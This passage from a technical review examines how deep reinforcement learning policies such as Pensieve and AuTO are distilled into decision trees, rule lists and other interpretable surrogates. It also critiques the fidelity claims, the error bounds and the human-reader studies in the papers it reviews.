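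Metis starts the conversion by collecting traces of states and actions while the teacher controls the system in simulation. It then fits a tree to these traces. When the tree drifts away from the teacher's path, the teacher takes over and Metis records what the teacher does from there. This repeats until the tree stays close to the teacher. In DAgger, the surrogate remains in control and the teacher only supplies labels. Metis therefore collects more examples of the teacher recovering, but probably fewer of the states that follow a long run of the tree's mistakes.

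Metis then resamples the records with VIPER's weights, which favour states where mistakes do more harm. In a non-peer-reviewed appendix, Meng and colleagues compared Pensieve trees with and without this step. Resampling improved the QoE on 73% of the network traces, with a median improvement of 1.5% over all traces. They suggest that operators can skip the step if performance isn't critical. The modest gain fits Garrido-Merchán's comparison, in which weighted and unweighted trees did almost equally well.

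The third step is cost-complexity pruning, CART's usual way of cutting back a tree. In symbols, the cost of a tree is

R_α = R + αL

where R is its error rate on the training examples, L its number of leaves and α the penalty per leaf. To decide which branch goes first, the method calculates for each inner node how much error it would add, per leaf removed, to replace the whole branch below that node with a single leaf:

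g = (R_leaf − R_branch) / (L_branch − 1)

R_branch is the error the branch currently contributes, R_leaf is the error of the single leaf that would replace it, and L_branch is the number of leaves in the branch. The algorithm prunes the branch with the lowest g first because, as α rises, that is the first branch whose reduction in error no longer outweighs the penalty for its extra leaves. It then recalculates g for the smaller tree.

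Suppose that collapsing a branch with five leaves would raise the tree's error from 10.0% to 10.4%. This removes four leaves, so the branch's g is 0.1 percentage points per leaf removed. Collapsing another branch, with two leaves, would raise the error by only 0.3 points but remove a single leaf, so its g is three times as high. The method therefore collapses the five-leaf branch first, even though this raises the error more in total. If R is computed on the resampled data, removing a branch that handles rare but critical states also raises R more than the frequency of those states suggests.

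Operators can prune the tree to whatever size suits them. Without pruning, Pensieve's tree had up to 1,000 leaves, enough to separate all its training examples, and Meng and colleagues cut it to 200. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this pruning method and use a different one in Trustee. The last step is to deploy the tree in place of the neural network.

Systems that plan across a whole network need a different method. RouteNet, for example, chooses paths for the traffic between many pairs of switches. Metis represents its output as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can each join any number of points. Each point represents a link in the network, and each edge represents a path by joining all the links it uses. Metis assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a path with one of its links, and scales down RouteNet's inputs by these numbers. It searches for numbers that leave RouteNet's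 output nearly unchanged while keeping their sum small and pushing each one towards 0 or 1. Pairings that stay near 1 are the decisions that matter most. In one case the first link of a route received 0.886 because it led to the shortest of three candidate paths. The numbers also help operators reroute traffic by hand. In 72% of the 750 comparisons that Meng and colleagues plotted, the detour that left the original path at the less critical link was faster.

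### Running the tree instead of the network

The 200-leaf tree streams video almost as well as Pensieve. On recordings of Norwegian mobile connections and American broadband, its average QoE differed from the network's by less than 0.6%, a small gap compared with the 14% advantage that Meng and colleagues report for Pensieve over older controllers. The tree also loads much faster and uses less memory. Pensieve's network adds 1,370 kilobytes to the video player's web page, which adds 9.36 seconds to the page's loading time on a 1,200 kbps connection. The tree adds 60 milliseconds, about 156 times less. While the video plays, the tree needs on average a quarter of the additional memory that the network needs.

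Speed matters even more for AuTO, a system trained by reinforcement learning to schedule data flows in a data centre so that they finish sooner. Its neural network takes 62 milliseconds on average to decide about one flow, and by then the short flows have finished. AuTO therefore uses one network to schedule long flows individually and another to set general queue thresholds for the short ones. Meng and colleagues converted both networks into trees, using a regression tree for the thresholds because they are numbers. Performance stayed within 2% of the original.

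The tree decides 26.8 times faster, in a little over 2 milliseconds. On traffic recorded from a data-mining workload, this speed could extend individual scheduling to 33% more flows and 46% more bytes. When Meng and colleagues let the tree also schedule medium-sized flows, average performance improved by 4.4% on this workload and by 1.5% on a web-search workload, although the tree had not been trained on any such flows. They also implemented the long-flow tree in about 1,000 lines of code for a programmable network card, where a decision took 9.37 microseconds.

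AuTO's trees have 2,000 leaves each, and Meng and colleagues do not try to read them. The results show that a tree can replace AuTO's networks, but they do not explain why AuTO schedules one flow before another.

Meng and colleagues argue for training a neural network first because a tree trained from scratch has difficulty reaching the same performance. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments to its parameters, and a tree's splits are awkward to adjust in this way. They also suggest that training a large network is like buying many lottery tickets, because it contains many smaller networks and one of them may turn out well. Meng and colleagues don't test these hypotheses, but the hypotheses suggest a compromise with Rudin, in which the network may be needed to find a good policy but an operator can discard it once a tree has copied the policy.

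### PiTree and its error bound

*PiTree* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already converted three bitrate controllers, Pensieve, HotDASH and RobustMPC, into decision trees. HotDASH extends Pensieve with a second neural network. RobustMPC has no neural network and chooses each chunk by solving an optimisation problem over the coming chunks, which can take longer than the chunk takes to play. Such controllers could run on servers instead of the viewer's device, but by the researchers' own extreme estimate, this could cost a site as large as YouTube millions of dollars a month.

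PiTree's conversion loop is DAgger without the option of sharing control. In the experiments it ran for 500 rounds, in a simulator that calculates only what happens from chunk to chunk, and took up to 2.3 hours. There are no VIPER weights. Instead, PiTree penalises a wrong bitrate by its distance from the right one:

ℓ = (r − r*)² / (R_max − R_min)²

Here r is the tree's bitrate, r* is the teacher's, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest bitrates available. On Pensieve's scale from 300 to 4,300 kbps, if the teacher chooses 4,300, a tree that chooses 2,850 has a loss of 0.13 and one that chooses 300 has a loss of 1. The loss does not depend on the rest of the state, so an error counts the same whether the buffer holds three seconds of video or thirty.

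The trees had 500 leaves for RobustMPC and 100 for each of the others. They matched their teachers in 80% of decisions for RobustMPC, 90% for Pensieve and 82% for HotDASH, and lost less than 3% of QoE on average. *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the work, confirms the 3% figure on newer and faster connections. QoE can be negative, which makes percentages awkward, so the researchers first rescaled it to have a mean and standard deviation of 1. A 3% loss is therefore roughly 0.03 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between sessions.

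In the longer paper's breakdown of QoE, Pensieve's tree had a median bitrate 2.6% below Pensieve's own, but it stalled and changed quality slightly less, so its choices seem a little more conservative. Meng and colleagues then tried the RobustMPC tree on two broadband connections and one mobile connection in China, for more than 50 hours of viewing. Its median QoE was at least 98% of RobustMPC's on all three, even though it was trained on recordings of other networks.

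For operators who want assurance about the worst case, Meng and colleagues offer a bound on the prediction error. In a video of T chunks, they claim, at least one of the trees from the loop satisfies

RMSE ≤ √((1 + log T) / T) × (R_max − R_min)

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far the tree's bitrates typically are from the teacher's, weighting large errors more heavily. For T = 49, the bound is 0.32 of the bitrate range, or about 1,260 kbps, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring bitrates. The measured errors were below 0.1 of the range.

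The proof has a gap, though. It relies on a theorem about learners that make a series of predictions. The theorem limits how much their total loss can exceed that of the best single prediction, which here is one fixed bitrate for the whole video. Meng and colleagues set the loss of this best fixed bitrate to zero, but it is zero only if the teacher never changes bitrate, in which case the controller wouldn't need a tree.

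A simple case shows that the bound can fail. If a teacher picks 1,850 kbps for half the chunks and 4,300 kbps for the other half, the best a tree with only one leaf can do is predict the midpoint, 3,075 kbps. This is always wrong by 1,225 kbps, or 0.31 of the range. For a video of 250 chunks, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.16, and because it does not depend on the number of leaves, it would have to hold for this tree too. The measured errors lie below the bound, which shows that those trees were good copies but does not make the theorem true.

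PiTree's other bound covers new sessions in which the tree is in control. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some tree from the loop has an average loss of at most the training loss plus a remainder of order 1/T, if the number of rounds is of order T log(1/δ). The bound adapts DAgger's theorem, which requires a convexity condition that decision trees do not meet. PiTree's squared loss is strongly convex in the predicted bitrate, but the condition applies to the model that the algorithm fits, and the average of two small trees may need many more leaves than either. Both bounds are also about bitrates, not QoE, so even a valid version would not limit the stalls that a wrong choice causes. The evidence for PiTree as a replacement is therefore the measured QoE.

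### Reading the Pensieve tree

Operators have to look inside the tree to get an explanation. A tree with 200 leaves has 199 splits, too many to take in at once, and Meng and colleagues print only the top four levels of the tree for Pensieve. Every split on the top two levels uses the bitrate of the last chunk. Lower levels also use the buffer, the throughput and how long the last download took.

A conference poster by Meng, Chen and colleagues shows an early version of the tree in *PiTree*, including its thresholds. The root splits at 975 kbps, and the next level splits at 525 and 1,525 kbps. Each threshold lies halfway between two available bitrates. The first two levels therefore sort states by whether the last chunk's bitrate was 300, 750, 1,200, or at least 1,850 kbps.

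Meng and colleagues consider the prominence of the last bitrate a new finding, because existing controllers start from the buffer or the throughput. The last bitrate's position at the top of the tree supports their view, since it has only five possible splits and CART is biased towards features with many.

However, the last bitrate is also Pensieve's own previous decision. If Pensieve chose 4,300 kbps four seconds ago, the connection was probably fast then and probably still is. The last bitrate would therefore predict the next one fairly well even if Pensieve used only throughput to choose. Rudin's objection applies here too, and an operator could test whether Pensieve uses the last bitrate by changing only that input and comparing the choices.

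Meng and colleagues took another approach and redesigned the network. Whereas all of Pensieve's inputs pass through the inner layers, they also connected the last bitrate straight to the output layer so that it could influence the choice more directly. They retrained both versions on the same data. The new network's QoE on test data was 5.1% higher on average, and it reached the old one's QoE in 550,000 fewer training epochs, which saved 23 hours. For comparison, Mao and colleagues had found that Pensieve fell 9.6% to 14.3% short of the best possible result, which they calculated as if future throughput were known in advance.

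The redesign shows that reading the tree led to a useful idea, but it is weaker evidence that the tree described Pensieve correctly. The last bitrate directly affects the QoE score through the penalty for abrupt changes, so easier access to it could help any network, whether or not the original one relied on it. Moving a different input, such as the buffer, in the same way would have shown whether the tree led to the right choice of input.

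#### The missing bitrates

The best-known finding about Pensieve in this work is a fault: of its six bitrates, it hardly ever chooses 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. A slow connection could explain why a controller avoids the highest bitrate, and a fast one could explain avoiding the lowest, but neither explains skipping bitrates in the middle. Meng and colleagues therefore ran Pensieve on simulated links with constant bandwidth, using a 1,000-second video.

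On a 3,000 kbps link, which carries about 2,850 kbps of video, the right bitrate for every chunk is 2,850 kbps. Pensieve chose it for 0.4% of chunks. For the rest, it alternated between 1,850 kbps, which let the buffer fill, and 4,300 kbps, which drained it. Three older controllers settled on 2,850 kbps, though one, rMPC, kept too little video in the buffer and playback stalled.

Under the simplest version of the QoE score, this oscillation lowers the reward. Suppose that a controller repeatedly picks 4,300 kbps for two chunks and then 1,850 kbps for three. Its average bitrate is 2.83 megabits per second, almost the same as with a steady 2,850 kbps. But every five chunks include one jump up and one drop down, each of which subtracts 2.45 from the reward. The average reward per chunk is therefore (2 × 4.3 + 3 × 1.85 − 2 × 2.45) / 5 = 1.85, the same as for a steady 1,850 kbps, compared with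 2.85 for a steady 2,850 kbps.

The fault is less serious elsewhere. On a 1,300 kbps link, Pensieve had a QoE of 0.983. This was lower than the 1.050 of a controller that uses only the buffer, but higher than the 0.904 of one based on throughput and the 0.803 of rMPC.

Meng and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Pensieve gives to each bitrate on the 3,000 kbps link. Its confidence was low for all of its choices, and the probability of 2,850 kbps was very low. They offer two explanations but test neither. Training may have rewarded a few good actions early on and kept reinforcing them until the others disappeared, which would call for more exploration during training. Or the training data may not have included a connection this steady, in which case the remedy would be more varied data.

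This fault could be found without a tree. Dethise, Canini and Kandula had already reported the missing bitrates in 2019, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Counting Pensieve's choices reveals them, and the test on constant links can also be run directly on the neural network. The tree did reproduce the fault, including the oscillation, as a faithful surrogate should.

The tree helped with the repair. Changing Pensieve itself would mean adjusting the reward and retraining for hours or days, and it might still not use the missing bitrates. A tree is fitted to a table of examples, which anyone can edit. Meng and colleagues duplicated examples of the two neglected bitrates until they made up around 1% of the data, then fitted a new tree. Its QoE was about 1% higher than Pensieve's on average, and 4% higher at the 75th percentile on the Norwegian mobile connections.

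They describe this as debugging the network, but it leaves Pensieve unchanged. The repaired tree is a new controller designed to differ from Pensieve, which makes it a less faithful explanation, though its higher QoE makes it a better replacement. The published gains were measured on recorded connections, so they don't show whether the repaired tree would still oscillate on a constant link.

#### How closely the tree matches

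Pensieve's tree agrees with the network on 84.3% of decisions, according to another of the unreviewed appendices. They therefore differ on about seven or eight choices in a video of 48 chunks, yet the tree loses less than 0.6% of QoE, so most of these disagreements evidently do little harm. Some may occur in states where Pensieve assigns similar probabilities to different bitrates. The disagreements hardly matter if the tree replaces the network, but they do matter to an operator who wants to know why Pensieve made a particular choice, because the tree would have chosen something else in about one case in six. Agreement is higher for AuTO's long flows, at 93.6%.

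Meng and colleagues compared these figures with results from LIME and LEMNA. Both methods explain single decisions, so the researchers adapted them by sorting the recorded decisions into 1 to 50 groups of similar states and fitting each method's regression model within every group. They repeated the procedure 100 times. LIME and LEMNA made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many wrong predictions as the trees, and their root-mean-square errors were 1.2 to 3.2 times as large.

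This supports the choice of trees for copying a whole policy. It doesn't show that LIME or LEMNA would explain a single decision badly, because neither method normally produces a regression model for a large group of states.

In the same appendices, Pensieve trees with as few as 20 leaves still matched the network better than LIME or LEMNA at their best, and accuracy varied by less than 10% over the whole range of sizes. An operator can read 20 rules in a few minutes, so a tree of this size may be a better choice than the 200-leaf tree for someone who wants to understand Pensieve. Meng and colleagues report the QoE only for the tree with 200 leaves, so it is unclear how well a 20-leaf tree would perform when streaming video.

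## Other rule forms and whether people can read them

Each step of a plain decision tree is easy to follow, but a complicated policy can need hundreds of leaves. Some researchers have changed the form of the rules so that fewer are needed, which usually makes each rule harder to read. Others keep plain trees and look for better ways to shrink them. Only a few have asked people to use the resulting trees or rules.

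### Soft trees and linear leaves

The three-leaf bitrate tree changes its answer abruptly. On a slow connection it picks 300 kbps with 8.9 seconds in the buffer and 1,200 kbps with 9.1. A *soft tree* replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. The buffer test, for example, could send a state to the right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(9 − b))

where b is the buffer in seconds. This gives 0.5 at 9 seconds, 0.62 at 9.5 and almost 1 at 15. Suppose that the buffer holds 9.5 seconds and that the throughput test sends the state to the low side with probability 0.95. The tree then gives 300 kbps a probability of 0.38, 1,200 kbps 0.59 and 2,850 kbps 0.03.

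Because these probabilities change smoothly when a threshold moves, gradient descent can adjust the thresholds as it adjusts the weights of a neural network. This removes the difficulty that Meng and colleagues gave as a reason for training a network first. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies such trees to balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and tracking wildfires, among other tasks.

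In a soft tree, a single path no longer explains a decision, because every leaf contributes to it. The tests can also be hard to read. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, describe earlier soft trees in which each node holds a small neural unit that combines the input features. With Pensieve's 25 inputs, such a node has 25 weights and an offset, so a tree with seven splits has 182 numbers to interpret. Keeping only the most important feature at each node after training turns a soft tree into a plain one, but this changes the policy, so its return has to be measured again.

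*Oblique trees* use definite tests, but each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for example "twice the buffer plus the throughput is above 20". They need fewer levels than plain trees, but Deproost and colleagues note that people find such tests harder to read than simple comparisons.

Another option is to keep the plain tests and put a linear formula in each leaf. This suits actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle, because a tree with a fixed answer in each leaf can only approximate a slope with many small steps. A bitrate controller could have a leaf that aims for 80% of recent throughput, where a plain tree would need a separate leaf for each bitrate. A reader can understand that formula at once, but a formula with 25 coefficients is harder to understand, especially if some of the features are correlated.

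Linear formulas perform badly when the actions are labels rather than quantities. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted plain trees, logistic regression and linear regression as surrogates for the same teachers. Logistic regression computes a separate score for each action, while linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. The teachers were trained with the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C on LunarLander and two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the teacher's.

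| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

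In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. A linear formula whose output falls midway between left and right therefore fires the main engine. The table leaves out the A2C teachers for the Atari games because they always chose the same action, which any surrogate can copy.

Logistic regression did surprisingly well, beating the tree on LunarLander for two of the three teachers. For the DQN teacher, its return was more than four times the tree's, although it matched the teacher in only 73% of states, compared with 78% for the tree.

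### Rule lists and logic programs

An *ordered rule list* is a series of rules in which the first one that applies decides. The bitrate tree becomes:

1. If the buffer is at most 9 seconds, choose 300 kbps.
2. If throughput is at most 2.4 Mbps, choose 1,200 kbps.
3. Otherwise, choose 2,850 kbps.

The second rule doesn't need to mention the buffer, because the first has already dealt with short buffers. This makes lists compact, but nobody can read a later rule correctly on its own. Someone who sees only the second rule would expect 1,200 kbps on a slow connection with three seconds in the buffer, but the full list chooses 300. To understand the fiftieth rule, a reader has to keep 49 exceptions in mind. A path through a tree, by contrast, contains all of its conditions.

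The rules in Garrido-Merchán's lists can also contain variables, which turns them into logic programs. He writes them in Prolog, a logic programming language. One possible rule is that if the agent has no key and the key lies in direction D, it should move in direction D. This one rule covers all four directions and works on a grid of any size.

Garrido-Merchán demonstrated the advantage on the DoorKey grid world, where he extracted a program of nine rules from a teacher on an 8 × 8 grid. Without further training, the program had an average return of 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that used the coordinates of each cell did as well as the program on the original grid but had a return of zero on the other two. He attributes the difference to the program's relational features, not to the use of a logic program instead of a tree. A tree with "direction of the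 key" among its features might therefore transfer just as well.

Somebody has to supply these features, and they help only if the task contains objects and relations. Pensieve's state is a list of measurements, as is the state in CartPole, where Garrido-Merchán's lists had lower returns than plain trees in all 15 training runs. He expected this and explains it with a lower bound on the number of rules. If the boundary between two actions slopes, rules with one threshold per feature can only follow it in steps. With B steps per feature and d features, the number of rules required can grow as B^(d−1). With ten steps, that is about 10 for two features, 1,000 for four and 10²⁴ for Pensieve's 25. Plain trees have the same problem, since each leaf corresponds to one such rule. This is the worst case, but Pensieve's 200-leaf tree shows that a real policy can be far simpler.

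Logic programs are also easy to edit, and Garrido-Merchán uses this to improve on the teacher. After extraction, an automatic search tries changes to the rules and keeps only those that raise the return. Like the repaired Pensieve tree, the edited program no longer describes the teacher. He tested the search on a task with two rooms, a key and a door. The task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate the return exactly. The edited programs were optimal in every run. When he cut the teacher's training short, they beat the teacher in all 15 runs, by 0.100 on average.

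### Regions around representative states

Deproost and colleagues use no tests at all. Their surrogate stores a set of representative states, and each new state follows the rule of whichever representative is nearest. This divides the state space into cells, known as a Voronoi diagram. With a fixed bitrate for each cell, the rule from the list above needs three representatives:

| Buffer (s) | Throughput (Mbps) | Bitrate (kbps) |
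|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 300 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 1,200 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 2,850 |

These give the right bitrate for all ten states in the invented table from the first section. The policy switches from 300 kbps to a higher bitrate at a buffer of 8.8 to 9.1 seconds, depending on the throughput, so it is almost the same as the list's.

This form appeals to people who think in typical cases, such as "this is like the situation with a short buffer". But which representative is nearest depends on the units. If throughput is in kbps instead of Mbps, differences in throughput outweigh differences in buffer. A state with three seconds of buffer and 1,000 kbps is then closest to the second representative, and the surrogate outputs 1,200 kbps instead of 300. Features therefore need careful scaling. With 25 features, a reader would also struggle to see why one representative is nearer than another.

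In the actual method, each cell has a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed answer. The algorithm decides where to put the cells:

1. It starts with a single cell and fits one linear formula to recorded decisions of the teacher.
2. In each cell, it picks out the states that are more than a minimum distance from the representative.
3. The teacher's critic, a network that estimates Q-values, rates the action that the surrogate would take in each of these states. The algorithm keeps a set share of the states, those with the lowest values.
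4. It groups these states into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a new representative.
5. It assigns all recorded states to their nearest representative, fits the formulas again and repeats the procedure.

The surrogate can thus be simple in most of the state space and more detailed where the policy is complicated. Deproost and colleagues report that a reasonably small set of linear formulas comes close to the original policy on several standard tasks.

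Step 3 has a weakness, because a low Q-value does not necessarily mean a bad decision. For example, when the bitrate policy that always picks 1,850 kbps has three seconds in the buffer, its own choice has a value of only 0.69, since some stalling is unavoidable at that bitrate. With ten seconds in the buffer, a surrogate that wrongly picks 4,300 kbps gets a value of 1.25, while the right choice has a value of 3.70. The algorithm would sooner add a cell for the first state, where the surrogate already agrees with the teacher, than for the second. VIPER avoids this by measuring the difference between the values of the right and wrong choices. The algorithm in step 3 also learns only from states that the teacher visited, so it has no protection against the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to prevent.

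### Pruning a tree by running it

Another approach keeps the plain decision tree but looks for a smaller one. Metis uses cost-complexity pruning, which evaluates a cut by the errors it adds on recorded examples. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* presents Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), which instead runs the pruned tree and measures its return.

DACP counts how often the tree visits each node while in control and tries to remove the least visited nodes first. A rarely visited node can still be vital, so DACP accepts a cut only if the return afterwards is at least

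R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), R₀ − Δ)

Here R₀ is the return of the unpruned tree, R_prev is the return after the last accepted cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest return allowed at any point. Suppose R₀ is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 140. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182. Small losses can add up, but the return cannot fall below 140. If a cut raises the return to 220, the last term keeps the next requirement at 190.

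Measuring the return after every cut takes a lot of computing time, so DACP removes nodes in batches. When a batch lowers the return too much, it halves the batch and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that must stay. After each cut it also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing any decision. Splits that lead to two leaves with the same action are common, and the pole-balancing tree in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* has two of them.

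The table compares the teachers' returns with those of the starting trees, which had up to 1,024 leaves and had not yet been pruned. The number after each ± is the spread.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
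| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees' returns often vary more than the teachers', most of all for the walking robot, so an average can hide some very bad episodes. On LunarLander with discrete actions, the tree beat its teacher by 84 points. The paper's tentative explanation is that the teacher had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. Whatever the reason, the tree must behave differently from the teacher in ways that affect its return, because an exact copy would have had a return of about 149.

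In most tasks, returns fell slowly as pruning went on, then steeply beyond some point. DACP did better in most tasks than two simpler methods, one that limits the tree's depth and one that stops splitting groups that are already nearly uniform. It pruned the CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance. VIPER's tree for a shorter version of CartPole had only two leaves, so pruning a large tree does not necessarily find the smallest one that works.

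For LunarLander with continuous actions, the paper gives returns at several stages of DACP:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

A tree with 32 leaves did better than one with 126, and some of the branches removed in between may have been harmful. But the returns vary so widely that part of the dip and recovery could be chance. Chance can also affect the pruning, because DACP compares average returns without allowing for it and can accept a harmful cut after a lucky set of episodes.

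DACP also does not check whether the pruned tree still agrees with the teacher. The 32-leaf tree lands the craft fairly well, but it may do so differently from the teacher. An analyst who wants to explain the teacher with this tree would have to measure fidelity again after pruning.

### Tests with human readers

The pruning paper measures readability by the number of leaves but acknowledges that this may be a poor measure, since a larger tree with meaningful features can be easier to understand than a smaller tree without them. Experiments with people could settle such questions, but the existing ones are small.

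Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested a tree for MsPacman. Their method extends SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao designed for tasks with two actions. A neural network reduces the game screen to 16 numbers, and the method computes a SHAP value for each number in each recorded state. It then sorts the states by their SHAP values into one cluster per action and looks for a state on the border between each pair of clusters. MsPacman has nine actions, so there are 36 pairs. The teacher labels these 36 border states with its own actions, and the method fits a tree to them.

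The participants were 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each saw four game states and the tree, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, and at the end the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The plan also included a second task, in which people watched pairs of game clips, one played by the teacher and one by a surrogate, and rated their trust in each.

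One path through the tree leads to action 7 when feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305, and feature 2 is at most 6,695. Anyone who can compare numbers can answer correctly without knowing anything about the game, so a correct answer shows that a person can follow the tree, but not that they understand the policy. None of the features has a known meaning, so the path doesn't show whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing from a ghost. Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning as a limitation.

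They nevertheless conclude that the method substantially improves human understanding of the agent's behaviour. The comprehension task cannot support this, because nobody attempted it without the tree or with another kind of explanation. The sample is also small. If 27 of 30 people answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. More participants would reduce this margin, but the result would still cover only four states and one tree.

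The participants also predicted the tree's action, not the teacher's, and the two can differ. In the same paper, a tree for RoadRunner earned more reward than its teacher but agreed with it in only 54.7% of states, so someone who read that tree perfectly would still be wrong about the teacher almost half the time. A high trust rating for such a tree would be misplaced if the reader wanted an explanation of the teacher. Trust ratings are also hard to interpret, since people may trust a tree simply because it is easy to follow.

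The *ReShap* paper, which shares two authors with the SILVER paper, reports a study with 50 participants. The task, the four trials and the trust scale are the same as in the SILVER paper, and much of the description is identical. However, ReShap trains its surrogates on all the states the teacher visits instead of a few border states. Qian and colleagues state that they based the four questions on ReShap's MsPacman tree, but this cannot be right. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. ReShap's tree first splits on feature 13, at a threshold of 0.81, so the questions don't give the information needed to get past that split. The features and the size of the values do fit the SILVER tree.

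The second paper most likely reuses the questions from the first, and perhaps some of the answers. It does not state whether its 50 participants include the original 30. The two studies should therefore not count as independent evidence, and the second probably provides no evidence of how well people read ReShap's own trees. The printed versions of those trees stop at a depth of three to keep them legible, but the returns and fidelity scores are for the full trees.

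ReShap also uses a language model to put the tree's decisions into words. For one MsPacman state, the explanation is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is easy to read but adds no information beyond the path through the tree. LunarLander's features do have physical meanings, so people can read its tree directly. For instance, the tree fires the main engine when the craft is descending quickly and isn't rotating to one side.

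*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used a different task. Participants saw the camera image from a self-driving robot and a logic program extracted from its neural network, then guessed which of two steering angles the robot would choose. Their accuracy was above the 50% expected from chance in every condition, and those who found the programs more satisfying also tended to do better. This task is closer to a test of understanding because participants had to predict the robot's behaviour. But the camera image alone may have been enough to beat chance, and the researchers call for more rigorous studies.

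The experiment in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) can separate these effects. Participants first watch a video of a car on a highway and predict what it will do. They then make the same kind of prediction with an explanation in one of four formats. The change between rounds is a rough measure of how much the explanation helps, although practice may account for some of it. Comparing the formats shows which helps most.

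A fair comparison with the original network is hard to arrange. In the user study for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers wanted people to work through both a tree and a neural network by hand. The pole-balancing network was too complicated for this, even without a hidden layer, so participants received a simplified one. Any advantage of the tree in that study is therefore over an easier network than the real one.

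Participants in the SILVER and ReShap studies had to follow a tree to its answer. An operator looking for faults has to notice instead that a rule makes no sense for the task, which requires features with known meanings and some knowledge of the field.

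## How Trustee extracts a tree

Trustee's intended readers are network experts who have to decide whether to let a trained model take over a task. Jacobs and colleagues set four requirements for a tree that could help them:

- The method must work on any model. Trustee needs only a function that returns the teacher's output for a given input.
- The tree must have high fidelity.
- The tree must have low complexity, which means that it is small and that its main branches make sense to an expert in the field.
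- The tree must be stable, so that most of its decisions do not depend on the random samples that went into making it.

High fidelity conflicts with low complexity. One tree that Trustee extracted from a classifier of network attacks had 899 nodes before pruning, far too many to read. Trustee therefore fits large trees, picks a faithful one and then prunes it.

### Earlier methods

Two older methods also work on any model. Craven and Shavlik published Trepan in 1995, as a way to extract trees from trained neural networks. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, introduced a method known as dtextract. They tested it on a controller for the cart-pole task and on a random forest, a model that combines many trees, for predicting the risk of diabetes. Jacobs and colleagues compare both with VIPER, Metis and their own method:

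| Method | Objective | Stops after | Works on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan | Fidelity | A set number of nodes | Yes |
| dtextract | Accuracy | A set number of nodes | Yes |
| VIPER | Return | A set number of rounds | No |
| Metis | Return | A set number of rounds | No |
| Trustee | Fidelity | A set number of rounds | Yes |

Limiting the number of nodes guarantees a small tree, but the tree may reach the limit before it includes an important branch. Methods that stop after a set number of rounds avoid this problem but tend to produce large trees. Metis then prunes its trees, but Jacobs and colleagues think its pruning does not account for what each rule contributes to the explanation.

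The comparison is rough in places. It lists dtextract's objective as accuracy, but dtextract's trees are meant to approximate the model, so this probably means accuracy in matching the model's outputs. In their table, Jacobs and colleagues list high fidelity only for Trustee, but they write in the same section that VIPER and Metis typically achieve it too.

Trustee uses only the rows it receives, whereas dtextract actively samples new training points. This lets dtextract capture the teacher's behavior where the original data are sparse.

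### The inner loop

Trustee usually starts from the dataset that trained the teacher, although it accepts other data. It runs the teacher on every row and uses the outputs as labels. Call the result D. Suppose that D holds 100,000 network flows, each made up of the packets of one connection, and that the teacher labels every flow as harmless or as some kind of attack. One round of the inner loop then works like this:

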